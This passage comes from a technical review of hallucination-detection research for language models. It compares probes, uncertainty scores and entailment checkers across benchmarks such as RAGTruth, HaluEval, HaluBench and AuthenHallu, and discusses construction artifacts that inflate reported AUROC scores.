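Each detector scores at least 0.09 higher on the mixed tasks than on its best single task. The single-task scores are modest, but mostly better than guessing. Probes can tell the tasks apart. Dubanowska and colleagues trained one to recognise the prompts for descriptions, and it did so perfectly. Those prompts contain data in JSON, a format full of brackets and field names.

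Descriptions are more likely to contain a hallucination, so knowing the task is useful. But whoever runs the product already knows the task and needs a detector to identify which descriptions are wrong. RAGTruth itself is not at fault, since Niu and colleagues reported results for each task separately.

Dubanowska and colleagues also tested whether detectors built on RAGTruth work on SQuAD, where Llama 2 7B answered questions about short passages.

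| Detector | AUROC on SQuAD, built on SQuAD | AUROC on SQuAD, built on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random forest probe (many decision trees) | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder probe (activations split into simpler features) | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA | Not reported | 0.55 |

The logistic regression probe also scored 0.51 when trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task, the one most like SQuAD. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that such detectors cannot currently generalise to new data.

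The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. ReDeEP did no better when its settings were tuned for SQuAD, so its result doesn't show a loss from transfer. The definition of an error also changed along with the data, because people labelled the answers in RAGTruth, while a Llama 3 70B judge labelled those for SQuAD by comparing them with reference answers.

The probes' AUROCs also appear to be balanced accuracies at a single threshold. For the sparse autoencoder probe on RAGTruth's questions, the published precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of 0.7106, which is exactly the published AUROC. On this measure, a probe that labels every answer the same way scores 0.5, even if its raw scores rank the answers well. Some of the drop on SQuAD may therefore come from a badly placed threshold. SAPLMA's published AUROC does not match its balanced accuracy in this way, and it is still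 only 0.55. The probes probably do transfer poorly, as GURI did between tasks, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

### A control that compares wording

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran a larger audit of 22 detection methods, using 12 open models and six datasets. They tested every method on Llama 3.3 70B and a few on the other models. The researchers report that in four of the datasets, including HaluEval, the model reads a prompt containing both a correct and a false answer instead of writing its own, and the detector examines the model's activations. A detector might then respond to differences in wording rather than to the model's knowledge.

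To measure those differences, they built a control called TXTEMB:

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

Here r_hal is the false answer and r_ref is the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of numbers, one per word, with higher numbers for words that are frequent in that text but rare in the others. The cosine is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. The formula gives one number per pair of answers, but AUROC is calculated from a score for each answer, so the researchers presumably compared every answer with the reference.

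TXTEMB reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu infer that any detector with a similar score there is detecting phrasing rather than hallucination. But TXTEMB uses the reference answer, which no deployed detector has. If the reference is "up to 40", comparing the two answers shows that "up to 60" is false, but the wording of "up to 60" alone does not. The 0.98 therefore shows that HaluEval's false answers use different words from its correct ones, but not that a detector without the reference could tell them apart.

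A better control gives a classifier only the answer, as Utama and colleagues did with synthetic summaries. For HaluEval, the nearest equivalent is Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings*. Nomic, which makes software for mapping datasets, plotted the answers in the HaluBench benchmark so that those with similar meanings lay close together. Hallucinated and sound answers formed separate clusters only among the answers taken from HaluEval. This suggests that a HaluEval answer alone often reveals its label. However, Nomic reports no classifier score, and it wrote the post with Patronus AI, which made HaluBench and had an interest in its own part of the benchmark appearing free of this flaw.

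The table shows AUROC for some of the methods on Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, which uses differences between activations at several upper layers. HaMI is another trained probe, and HaloScope needs no labels.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TXTEMB | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
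| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The most direct evidence for a benchmark artifact is a second run of DRIFT on HaluEval, in which the model wrote its own answers and AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the drop to the artifact, but the second run also replaced errors that ChatGPT had written on request with natural ones, which may be harder to detect.

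They also conclude that most established detectors fall to near chance without the artifact. Their results don't quite support this, because most methods failed on every benchmark, and 15 of the 22 scored 0.58 or less on HaluEval even with the artifact in place. The conclusion does fit a few methods, such as DRIFT and HaMI, which scored high on HaluEval and near chance on RAGTruth.

### What HaluBench contains

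On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged an AUROC of 0.88 over the 12 models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu take this as the main sign that some detectors work without an artifact. They describe HaluBench as a set of freely written model answers that an automated judge labelled afterwards.

*Lynx* (2024), the paper that introduced HaluBench, gives a different account:

| Origin | Items | How the hallucinated answers arose |
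|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 10,000 | ChatGPT wrote them on request |
| Four sets of questions on finance, medicine and general reading | 4,000 | GPT-4o made small changes to correct answers |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Natural errors |

About two thirds of HaluBench is therefore HaluEval, the dataset with the clearest artifact. Only 6% consists of answers that a model wrote while trying to do its task, and 160 of those 900 answers contain a hallucination. The high scores of SAPLMA and DRIFT cannot show that they work on natural errors. Consistent results over 12 models do not show this either, since all 12 read the same texts and could all register the same cue. The overlap would also explain why DRIFT, when trained on HaluEval, did better on HaluBench (0.73) than on any other new dataset. It does not explain why SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval. The prompts may have differed,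 and a prompt that contains both answers would give a probe less useful information.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's near-chance scores on RAGTruth, which they call an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use activations, need the same care. Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression probe scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within each task, and SAPLMA reached 0.89 on Mistral 7B's answers to questions. One likely reason for the near-chance scores is that RAGTruth's human labels apply to answers by six models from 2023, which do not include Llama 3.3 70B. If Llama 3.3 read those older answers, its activations may reveal less than those of the model that wrote them. If it wrote new answers, the labels do not apply. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also used only 500 answers, whereas RAGTruth's standard split has about 2,500 training answers per generator.

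Several of *PARALLAX*'s figures also conflict. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, is 0.55, 0.89 or 0.40 depending on the table. The text says every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the main table includes a 0.39 and a 0.78. The paper's best-supported finding is that high scores on HaluEval are weak evidence of good detection elsewhere, and its ranking of individual detectors is much less reliable.

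### False answers written from memory

If prompting a model to write false answers leaves traces in the text, false answers written by people should be harder to detect. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, tested this with 212 questions on subjects such as programming, finance and medicine. A non-expert answered each one from memory, producing confident but wrong answers. Marín kept these answers within 20% of the length of the correct ones to rule out length as a cue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote plausible false answers to the same questions.

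The test uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. For a question q, a correct answer g and a false answer c, the method succeeds if

cos(q, g) > cos(q, c)

The test requires the correct answer to be closer to the question than the false one is. Guessing would succeed half the time. Marín ran the test with four encoders, and also on 500 pairs from HaluEval.

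| Encoder | HaluEval | Person, from memory | Claude, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 97% | 78% | 76% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 97% | 72% | 73% |
| gte-small | 88% | 69% | 74% |

HaluEval is clearly the easiest of the three. An entailment model showed a similar gap, with an AUROC of 0.75 on HaluEval and 0.54 on the person's answers. Marín argues that a method that scores 95% on HaluEval is most likely detecting traces of the instruction to write something false. But prompting alone can't explain the gap, because Claude also wrote under such an instruction and its answers were about as hard to detect as the person's.

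Something more specific to HaluEval must be involved. With the first encoder in the table, the average similarity between the correct and false answers was 0.11 on HaluEval, 0.72 for the person's answers and 0.86 for Claude's. That is very low for two answers to the same question, and hard to reconcile with Li, Cheng and colleagues' view that HaluEval's false answers look highly similar to the correct ones. HaluEval also has different questions, an older model wrote its false answers, and Marín did not match their lengths. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

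It also has limits as a guide to real use. One English speaker wrote all the human answers, so the results may reflect that person's habits. None of the three sets contains natural errors by a language model. The method also needs the correct answer for comparison, so it can measure how different two answers are but could not serve as a detector in a product.

The type of question mattered at least as much as who wrote the answer. Among the person's answers, the method succeeded on 88% in subjects that call for explaining how something works, but on only 57% in subjects where answers follow a fixed template. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the person described a correction to protein folding, which brought in vocabulary from another topic. When asked what the database command GROUP BY does, they described splitting a query across machines, which is just as wrong but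 has the form and vocabulary of a correct answer.

### Errors that resemble correct answers

Marín uses a separate class, "factual error within frame", for wrong answers that share the vocabulary, names and sentence structure of correct ones. His example is giving "Sydney" as the capital of Australia instead of "Canberra". Encoders learn to place texts that occur in similar contexts close together, whether or not the texts are true. He therefore predicts that no method based on the angles between question and answer embeddings can separate these errors from correct answers.

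He tested the prediction on TruthfulQA, which pairs each of 817 questions with a true answer and a common misconception. His own score, which measures whether an answer lies in the usual direction from its question, had an AUROC of 0.54 on held-out questions, close to chance. Similarity to the question had an AUROC of 0.37 and an entailment model 0.31, both below 0.5 because these methods tended to rate the misconception above the true answer. Reversing their rankings would give 0.63 and 0.69, so the two kinds of answer differ measurably, but in the opposite direction from the one the methods were built to detect.

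A logistic regression trained on the embeddings reached 0.73. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more cautious than the false ones. He did not check this by matching the answers for length. If he is right, TruthfulQA also has an artifact of how it was made, even though no model was asked to write its false answers.

If correct, this view would weaken one of the more positive results in *PARALLAX*. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat the TruthfulQA scores of SAPLMA (0.75) and DRIFT (0.73) as evidence of a real internal signal, but a simple classifier on embeddings does about as well. DRIFT also fails their own test, which flags any score within 0.05 of TXTEMB's, because TXTEMB scores 0.69.

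Marín defines this class of errors narrowly, by where an answer's embedding lies, so it is partly true by definition that embeddings cannot detect them. Other detectors may still catch them. For example, an entailment model given a document that names Canberra as the capital can compare that name directly with the one in the answer.

### Whether a detector uses the artifact

Defenders of benchmark results can accept that a dataset contains an artifact but deny that a given detector relies on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue this for entailment models. Their main dataset, SNLI, asks whether a first sentence supports a second, contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier given only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, so the dataset has a strong artifact. The same kind of model was right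 91% of the time when given both sentences. These scores don't show whether it used the artifact for most of its correct answers or compared the sentences throughout.

To find out, Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that simple models had got right, probably thanks to the artifact, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. In one example, the second sentence is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original first sentence puts her in a green field, so the two conflict. The rewritten one puts her in the Sahara, so the second sentence follows. A model that relies on the wording of the second sentence would still answer "contradicts".

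They made 600 such examples, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset. The full model got about three quarters of them right, while a simple word-count model scored 16% on one half and 24% on the other. So the full model had mostly learned to use the context, despite training on data with an artifact. However, it got only 42% right on changes from "neither" to "supports".

The same test would work for any hallucination detector that checks answers against a source. The detector would get the answer "up to 60 passengers" twice, once with the original note about the Orrin ferry and once with a note that puts the capacity at 60. It should flag the answer only with the original note. If it flags the answer both times, it is probably reacting to the answer alone. The three audits show that high scores are possible without detecting errors, and for RAGTruth, how much a score drops without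 the cue. None of them includes this test, so they don't show how far most individual detectors depend on the cues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) adds that removing the source would not show this either, because a detector may behave oddly on an unfamiliar kind of input.

Detectors that use no source need other checks, such as holding a suspected cue constant. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorts outputs into four equal groups by length and reports an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98 for its detector within each group, so length cannot account for most of the detector's performance. The AUROC was 0.87 among the longest tenth of outputs, but that group had only 31 examples.

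*The First Token Knows* (2026) uses a statistical correction instead. Its detector scores a model's confidence from the start of the answer, and longer answers got lower scores. That could happen just because wrong answers are both longer and less confident. After the researchers removed the effect of correctness, the correlation with length on PopQA, one of two sets of factual questions, shrank from between −0.13 and −0.16 to between −0.02 and −0.04. On the other set, TriviaQA, it stayed at about −0.18 for two of the three models, so length still had some influence there.

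Checks like these rule out one cue at a time, so a dataset can pass them and still have an artifact. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) looked at SNLI examples that researchers had treated as hard because a classifier could not solve them from the second sentence alone. Adding one word from the first sentence let a classifier solve 15% of them.

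## The view that detection needs no list of error types

Mismatched error types and construction artifacts both come from a detector's labelled training examples. Some researchers therefore prefer methods that work without these examples, such as entailment models, comparisons of repeated samples, uncertainty scores and general models used as judges. These methods don't use a list of error types, so they can't overfit to one, and a developer can use them on a new product from the first day.

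Some of the evidence above supports this view. Claude Opus 4.7 found most of the real errors in HalluPeer's peer reviews, with very few false alarms, without being trained on the project's error types. But several label-free methods scored close to chance in the *PARALLAX* audit. Each method responds to a sign that often accompanies an error, such as disagreement or low probability, and misses errors that lack it.

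### What each method measures and misses

Li and colleagues include a version of SelfCheckGPT in OpenHalDet that uses the extra samples as if they were source documents. For each sentence of the main answer, an entailment model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts it. The method averages these probabilities over the K samples, and the worst sentence gives the score for the whole answer:

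score = maxⱼ (1/K) Σₖ P(sample k contradicts sentence j)

Suppose a generator with no note to read answers that the Orrin ferry carries 60 passengers. Of five extra samples, four give 40, each with a contradiction probability of 0.95, and one gives 60, with a probability of 0.02. The score is the average of these probabilities, 0.76. If all five samples give 60, the score is 0.02, as low as for a correct answer.

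Semantic entropy has the same weakness, since it is zero whenever every sample repeats the same mistake.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these mistakes self-consistent errors. It found that other errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became more common. All four types of detector it tested struggled with them. If this pattern continues, sampling-based detection will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

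A small calculation shows how much this can limit a detector. Suppose that all samples agree for 40% of wrong answers and for 70% of correct ones. A detector that sees only agreement can't separate the wrong answers from the correct ones when both are unanimous, so it gets half of those pairs right. It also ranks a unanimous wrong answer as safer than a correct answer on which the samples disagree. Its AUROC is

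(0.6 × 0.7) + ½(0.4 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.3)q = 0.56 + 0.18q

where q is its AUROC on the answers with some disagreement. Even with perfect ranking there (q = 1), it can't exceed 0.74.

Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, reach a similar conclusion by measuring how consistent models' answers are across prompts. They found over 50% inconsistency on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, and concluded that detection techniques detect consistency, not correctness. The two differ because a model can answer correctly for only some wordings of a question, or give the same false answer for all of them.

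For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is. It is 1.11 if each token has a probability of 0.9, and 5 if each has a probability of 0.2. A detector that relies on it can therefore flag a true statement because it contains a rare name or an unusual phrase, and can miss a popular misconception.

An entailment model with a good source can catch errors that the generator makes consistently, because the evidence comes from outside the generator. Without a document that settles the question, it may score a confidently stated falsehood above the truth. On TruthfulQA, the entailment model in Marín's experiment usually rated the common misconception above the true answer.

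A generator that judges its own answer without a source has the same gaps in its knowledge as when it wrote the answer, while a second model may have different ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that self-consistent errors often differ between models, and introduces a probe that combines the generator's activations with those of another model. The probe was much better at detecting these errors in three model families. It reads activations rather than text, as a judge would, but the result is still a reason to choose a judge from a different family than the generator.

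### Confident errors from misleading patterns

A model can give a confident wrong answer because it has learned a pattern that usually holds in its training data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by inventing 20,000 people, each with a full name and six attributes, such as a birth city, a university and an employer. They linked surnames to attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace.

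A number ρ between 0 and 1 set the strength of the link. With probability ρ, a person received the attribute assigned to their surname. Otherwise, a program picked one of the n possible values at random, and this value could still match by chance. The surname therefore predicted the attribute with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

The researchers trained small models similar to GPT-2 on 50 short descriptions of each of 10,000 people, then on questions and answers covering half of those people. To test detection, they asked for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of invented variants with the same first name and surname but a new middle name. The variants were not in the training data, so any birthplace the model gave for one counted as a hallucination.

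Wang and colleagues tested perplexity, two entropy scores based on word probabilities, a score based on attention, and linear probes. Some of these worked well at ρ = 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most methods did badly at 0.9. The same happened when they further trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the invented people.

Confidence scores work less well as ρ rises. At ρ = 0, the model has no basis for guessing where an unfamiliar person was born, so it spreads its probability over many cities. At ρ = 0.9, the surname points to one city, so the model is confident whether or not it has seen the person. Training the models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as ρ rose, and larger models, with up to about a billion parameters, did no better.

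Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for kernel regression, a simpler kind of model. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. In one region of the data, 99% of examples share a label, so the average label there is 0.98 or −0.98. Elsewhere the labels are random and average 0. The detector flags a prediction f(x) as a hallucination if

|f(x)| < τ

With enough data, a model that generalises well comes close to these averages. If the threshold τ is below 0.98, the model is therefore confident about new examples in the patterned region, and the detector flags none of them. A model that only memorises its training examples avoids this problem, but it can't generalise.

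Both the proof and the experiment count every confident answer about an unseen case as a hallucination, even though most of these guesses would be right. In the proof, the confident prediction fits 99% of new cases in the patterned region. A birthplace guessed from a surname at ρ = 0.9 would fit about 90% of new people drawn the same way. So the results show that confidence can't distinguish a remembered fact from a well-founded guess. The harm in real use comes from the minority of guesses that are wrong, and a confidence score doesn't flag them.

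The paper gives an example of this kind from a real model. Asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Wang and colleagues measured how closely two terms are associated by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention at least one. For "computer scientist", this overlap was 0.0785 with the wrong society and 0.0099 with the right one. An entailment model could catch this error if it had a document that named the society.

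The researchers then applied this measure to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and sorted models' answers into five groups by overlap. In models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, stated confidence and agreement across ten answers both rose with overlap. That alone is weak evidence of confident errors, since correct answers are often closely associated with their questions too. Stronger evidence comes from two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on which all the detectors did worse as overlap rose. Most barely beat chance in the highest-overlap group.

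### Matching detectors to causes

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, study confident errors by models that have the relevant fact. In one example, a model is asked which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton. According to the researchers, "Warner Bros. Records" activates a strong association with Clapton that outweighs the clue about the All-Stars.

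They call an association of this sort a key. Leaving out the rest of the prompt, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

P(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) P(y | x, k)

Here P(k | x) is the probability that the question activates key k, and P(y | x, k) is the probability of the answer once it has. Tong and colleagues use this to divide hallucinations by cause:

- Knowledge deficit: the right key is active, but the model has no clear preference for the right answer.
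- Wrong knowledge: the right key leads confidently to a wrong answer.
- Context distraction: the right key would give the right answer, but the question makes a wrong key more probable.
- Unstable inference: several keys or lines of reasoning are about equally probable, so the answer varies between runs.

They expect uncertainty scores and probes to suit knowledge deficits and unstable inference, and outside evidence to work best against wrong knowledge, which a model can state confidently and consistently. For context distraction, they built their own detector. It blanks out each part of the question in turn and measures how the model's preference between two candidate answers shifts. It then deletes an influential part and repeats the process. If the original answer was wrong, deleting the misleading clue often makes the model prefer the right one. If the original answer was right, deleting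 the decisive clue tends to leave the model with no clear preference. A classifier trained on answers labeled right or wrong learns to distinguish these patterns, so the method needs those labels but no error types.

The next table gives AUROC on answers by Llama 3.1 8B. In ScientistQA, the model chooses between two people, and the "known" subset is limited to questions where a separate check showed that the model had the facts. TriviaQA has general knowledge questions, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and DROP has questions about a passage. MiniCheck is a fact-checking model that compares an answer with evidence.

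| Method | Kind | ScientistQA, known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting clues | Perturbation | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Middle-layer probe | Activations | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 |
| ICR Probe | Activations | 0.573 | 0.569 | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.837 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Uncertainty | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
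| SeSE | Uncertainty | 0.560 | 0.552 | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.749 |
| Semantic entropy | Uncertainty | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| MiniCheck, given answer only | Evidence | 0.717 | 0.809 | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.604 |
| MiniCheck, both candidates | Evidence | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |

Detectors that use no list of error types still have blind spots. Semantic entropy performs close to chance when a model has the facts but still answers wrongly. MiniCheck is nearly perfect on ScientistQA, where it receives full profiles of the scientists, but close to chance on GSM8K, where the answer has to be worked out.

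Tong and colleagues also estimated how common each cause was, using repeated answers and separate tests of what the model knew. The shares add up to slightly less than 100%.

| Cause | ScientistQA, known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | 15% | 43% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Wrong knowledge | 0% | 5% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Context distraction | 57% | 35% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
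| Unstable inference | 26% | 15% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

These shares fit the theory on ScientistQA and DROP. Context distraction causes most of the errors on DROP and on the known questions, and deleting clues works well there. TriviaQA doesn't fit. Only 11% of its errors come from context distraction, yet deleting clues scores higher there than on any other benchmark in the table. Wrong knowledge is the most common cause, but both versions of MiniCheck do worse than deleting clues. GSM8K fits only partly, which the researchers attribute to distraction in mathematics being spread over many reasoning steps. They assigned the causes after the fact and with different rules for each benchmark, so developers can't yet use the scheme to choose a detector in advance.

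The comparison also gives the methods different information. The clue-deletion method uses two candidate answers, and on TriviaQA one of them is always correct. When Tong and colleagues withheld the alternative answer, AUROC fell by 0.07 for Llama on TriviaQA and by 0.18 for Qwen on DROP. The method still worked, but its lead over the uncertainty scores is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

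Hallucinations can have mixed causes, which is a good reason to combine detection methods. On GSM8K, adding either activations or uncertainty scores to the clue-deleting detector raised AUROC from 0.747 to 0.821.

### Sixteen methods on the same answers

OpenHalDet gives the broadest current comparison of these methods. Li and colleagues ran prompts from all 17 datasets through four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and every detector scored the same answers. Methods that compare samples used the same five extra answers per prompt. Trained methods learned from 60% of each dataset, with 20% held back for testing. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA is the only method in the table that trains on labelled answers.

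| Method | Questions | Retrieved documents | Summaries | Mathematics | Science | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT, text similarity | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
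| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

A method that uses no list of error types can still work unevenly across tasks. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT detects hallucinations well in mathematics but performs close to chance on science problems and code. Its entailment model was trained on ordinary sentences, which may explain the result on code. Few people would have predicted the gap between mathematics and science, so developers have to measure such gaps.

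Semantic entropy's low score in mathematics may partly come from the implementation, which weights samples by their total probability. If the log-probabilities of two long solutions differ by 10, one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other. The entropy is then close to zero even if the solutions disagree.

The best training-free method also depends on the generator. Averaged over all datasets, self-evaluation scored highest on both Qwen models (0.72 and 0.71), perplexity on the larger Llama model (0.73), and the text-similarity version of SelfCheckGPT on the smaller one (0.69). None of the 16 methods exceeded 0.70 on summaries with any of the four generators.

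The best trained probe beat the best untrained method by 0.04 to 0.06 on each generator. But each probe was trained on the same dataset it was tested on, so the comparison leaves out the main advantage of untrained methods: they need no labels from the new task. Overlap between training and test questions can also raise a probe's score substantially. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, the middle-layer probe's AUROC on known ScientistQA questions rose from 0.73 to 0.90 when questions about the same people could appear in both sets.

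OpenHalDet's scoring rule also makes weak detectors look better than they are. The researchers use the test set to choose the direction of each detector's score, so a method that ranks answers backwards with an AUROC of 0.42 appears as 0.58. None of the hundreds of published values is below 0.50, although some of the test sets are so small that a useless detector could score below 0.50 by chance. In one case, the test set for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, had only 33 answers. Someone who deploys a detector without labelled answers can't reverse a backwards ranking because they don't know that it is backwards.

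When methods have similar scores, running time may determine which one to use. On the smallest generator, perplexity took 4.5 seconds per 100 answers, while both versions of SelfCheckGPT took about 440 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating the extra samples. Over the four datasets in this timing test, the average AUROC was 0.77 for perplexity and 0.77 and 0.79 for the two versions of SelfCheckGPT.

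### The case for narrow detectors

Dubanowska and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the failures of general detectors and recommend building detectors for a few specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination.

Their main reason is that "hallucination" has no precise definition. Earlier research had traced simpler behaviours, such as refusing a request, to a single direction in a model's activations, but researchers do not agree that hallucination in general can be traced this way. They compare the situation to the long controversy over polygraphs. They also point to research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to fool a classifier. Defences against these often seemed to work until someone tested them properly, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini advised his colleagues to restrict the scope of a defence instead of trying to cover every case.

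Dubanowska and colleagues suggest two targets for detection. One detector would check whether the model has information about the person or thing in question, so it would flag any answer about the Orrin ferry from a model whose training data never mentioned it. Another would detect when a model switches from using the document to using what it learned in training, as when it answers "60" although the note gives 40. Such a switch is only a warning sign, since the two sources often agree.

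They did not build either detector, but Tong and colleagues' method gives the idea some support. It targets one cause of error, and it worked better on questions where the model had the facts (0.910) than on all ScientistQA questions (0.794). After training only on ScientistQA, it scored 0.931 with Llama and about 0.85 with Mistral and Qwen on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. It transferred between subjects much better than Vaddi and Vaddi's probes did. However, the new questions had the same two-candidate format, and the test included only those where the model knew the facts about both candidates.

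Narrow detectors also require a written list of error types, which brings back the problem of coverage. A product would need several detectors, and their false alarms would add up. If ten detectors each independently flag 5% of sound answers, together they flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of sound answers.

A clear definition also doesn't guarantee that a detector works. Wang and colleagues' experiment with invented people tested something very close to the first of these proposals, since the detectors had to distinguish people who appeared in the model's training data from people who did not. The linear probes still got worse as surnames became better predictors of birthplace.

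## Which errors in real use the taxonomies leave out

A list of error types, for either a narrow detector or a general one, is useful only if it matches the errors that occur in real use. Most of the test sets described so far can't show whether a list does, because researchers chose the requests, wrote the errors, or did both.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) presents AuthenHallu, a dataset of 400 real conversations that people held with 25 language models between April and August 2023. Each conversation has two requests and two responses, for a total of 800 exchanges.

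### Errors in 800 real exchanges

Annotators found a hallucination in 251 of the 800 responses (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 conversations. They labeled each hallucinated response with one of three types from the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

| Type | What the response conflicts with | Responses | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-conflicting | Established facts | 157 | 62.5% |
| Input-conflicting | The user's request | 85 | 33.9% |
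| Context-conflicting | The model's own text | 9 | 3.6% |

In AuthenHallu, one response labelled fact-conflicting gets the physics of a falling object wrong. In an input-conflicting example, a user asks how to make amphetamines and the model describes what they are, which is unhelpful but not necessarily false. In the context-conflicting example, a puzzle about the prices of a bat and a ball, the model sets up the right equation and then handles it inconsistently. Most people would call that an algebra mistake, but the annotators had no label for algebra mistakes or for "none of these". All 251 errors therefore had to fit the available labels, so AuthenHallu can't show how complete those labels are.

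Mathematics and dates had the highest error rates, at 60% each, followed by questions about AI models at 42% and medical questions at 36%. Six topics, including jokes and greetings, had no hallucinations. These rates are rough, because an average topic has only 33 exchanges. The labels are also uncertain. Three annotators independently labelled half of the conversations, and their agreement on whether a response contained a hallucination had a kappa of 0.591. One annotator labelled the other half alone.

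Ren and colleagues started with a public collection of a million chats and discarded nearly all of them. They removed chats in other languages, chats that didn't have exactly two exchanges, unsafe content, text with redacted names, and requests shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. They also dropped groups of requests that were mainly about stories or code, because such output is hard to judge objectively.

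These exclusions affect the mix of errors as well as the number of chats. A request to summarise a pasted report will usually exceed 156 words, so the dataset contains few errors in handling a long source. A model has little opportunity to contradict itself in two exchanges, which may be why only nine errors were self-contradictions. The researchers kept the conversations closest to the centre of each topic group, so the sample is typical but probably leaves out unusual requests and the errors that go with them.

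The models are also old. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, appears in 46% of the conversations, and GPT-4 in about 1%. The 31.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often current assistants hallucinate, especially when they can search the web, read uploaded files or act as agents.

Ren and colleagues also tested six open models as detectors, with a definition of hallucination in the prompt. The best, Qwen3-32B, reached an F1 of 64% (precision 63%, recall 65%). Flagging every response would have given an F1 of 48%. Majority votes among several models did no better than Qwen3-32B alone, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. In a separate test, the researchers told the models that a response was hallucinated and asked them to name the type of hallucination. Gemma-3-27B did best overall but identified none of the nine context-conflicting errors, and no model exceeded an F1 of 22%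 on them.

### Errors that spread

AuthenHallu gives each response one error type, however many errors it contains, and HAD can mark only one wrong span. Real errors often come in groups, because a model builds on what it has already written. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to match three regions to the labels X, Y and Z. The agent gets the match wrong in its first step, passes the mistake to a Python program and reports a wrong result, although each later step follows correctly from the one before.

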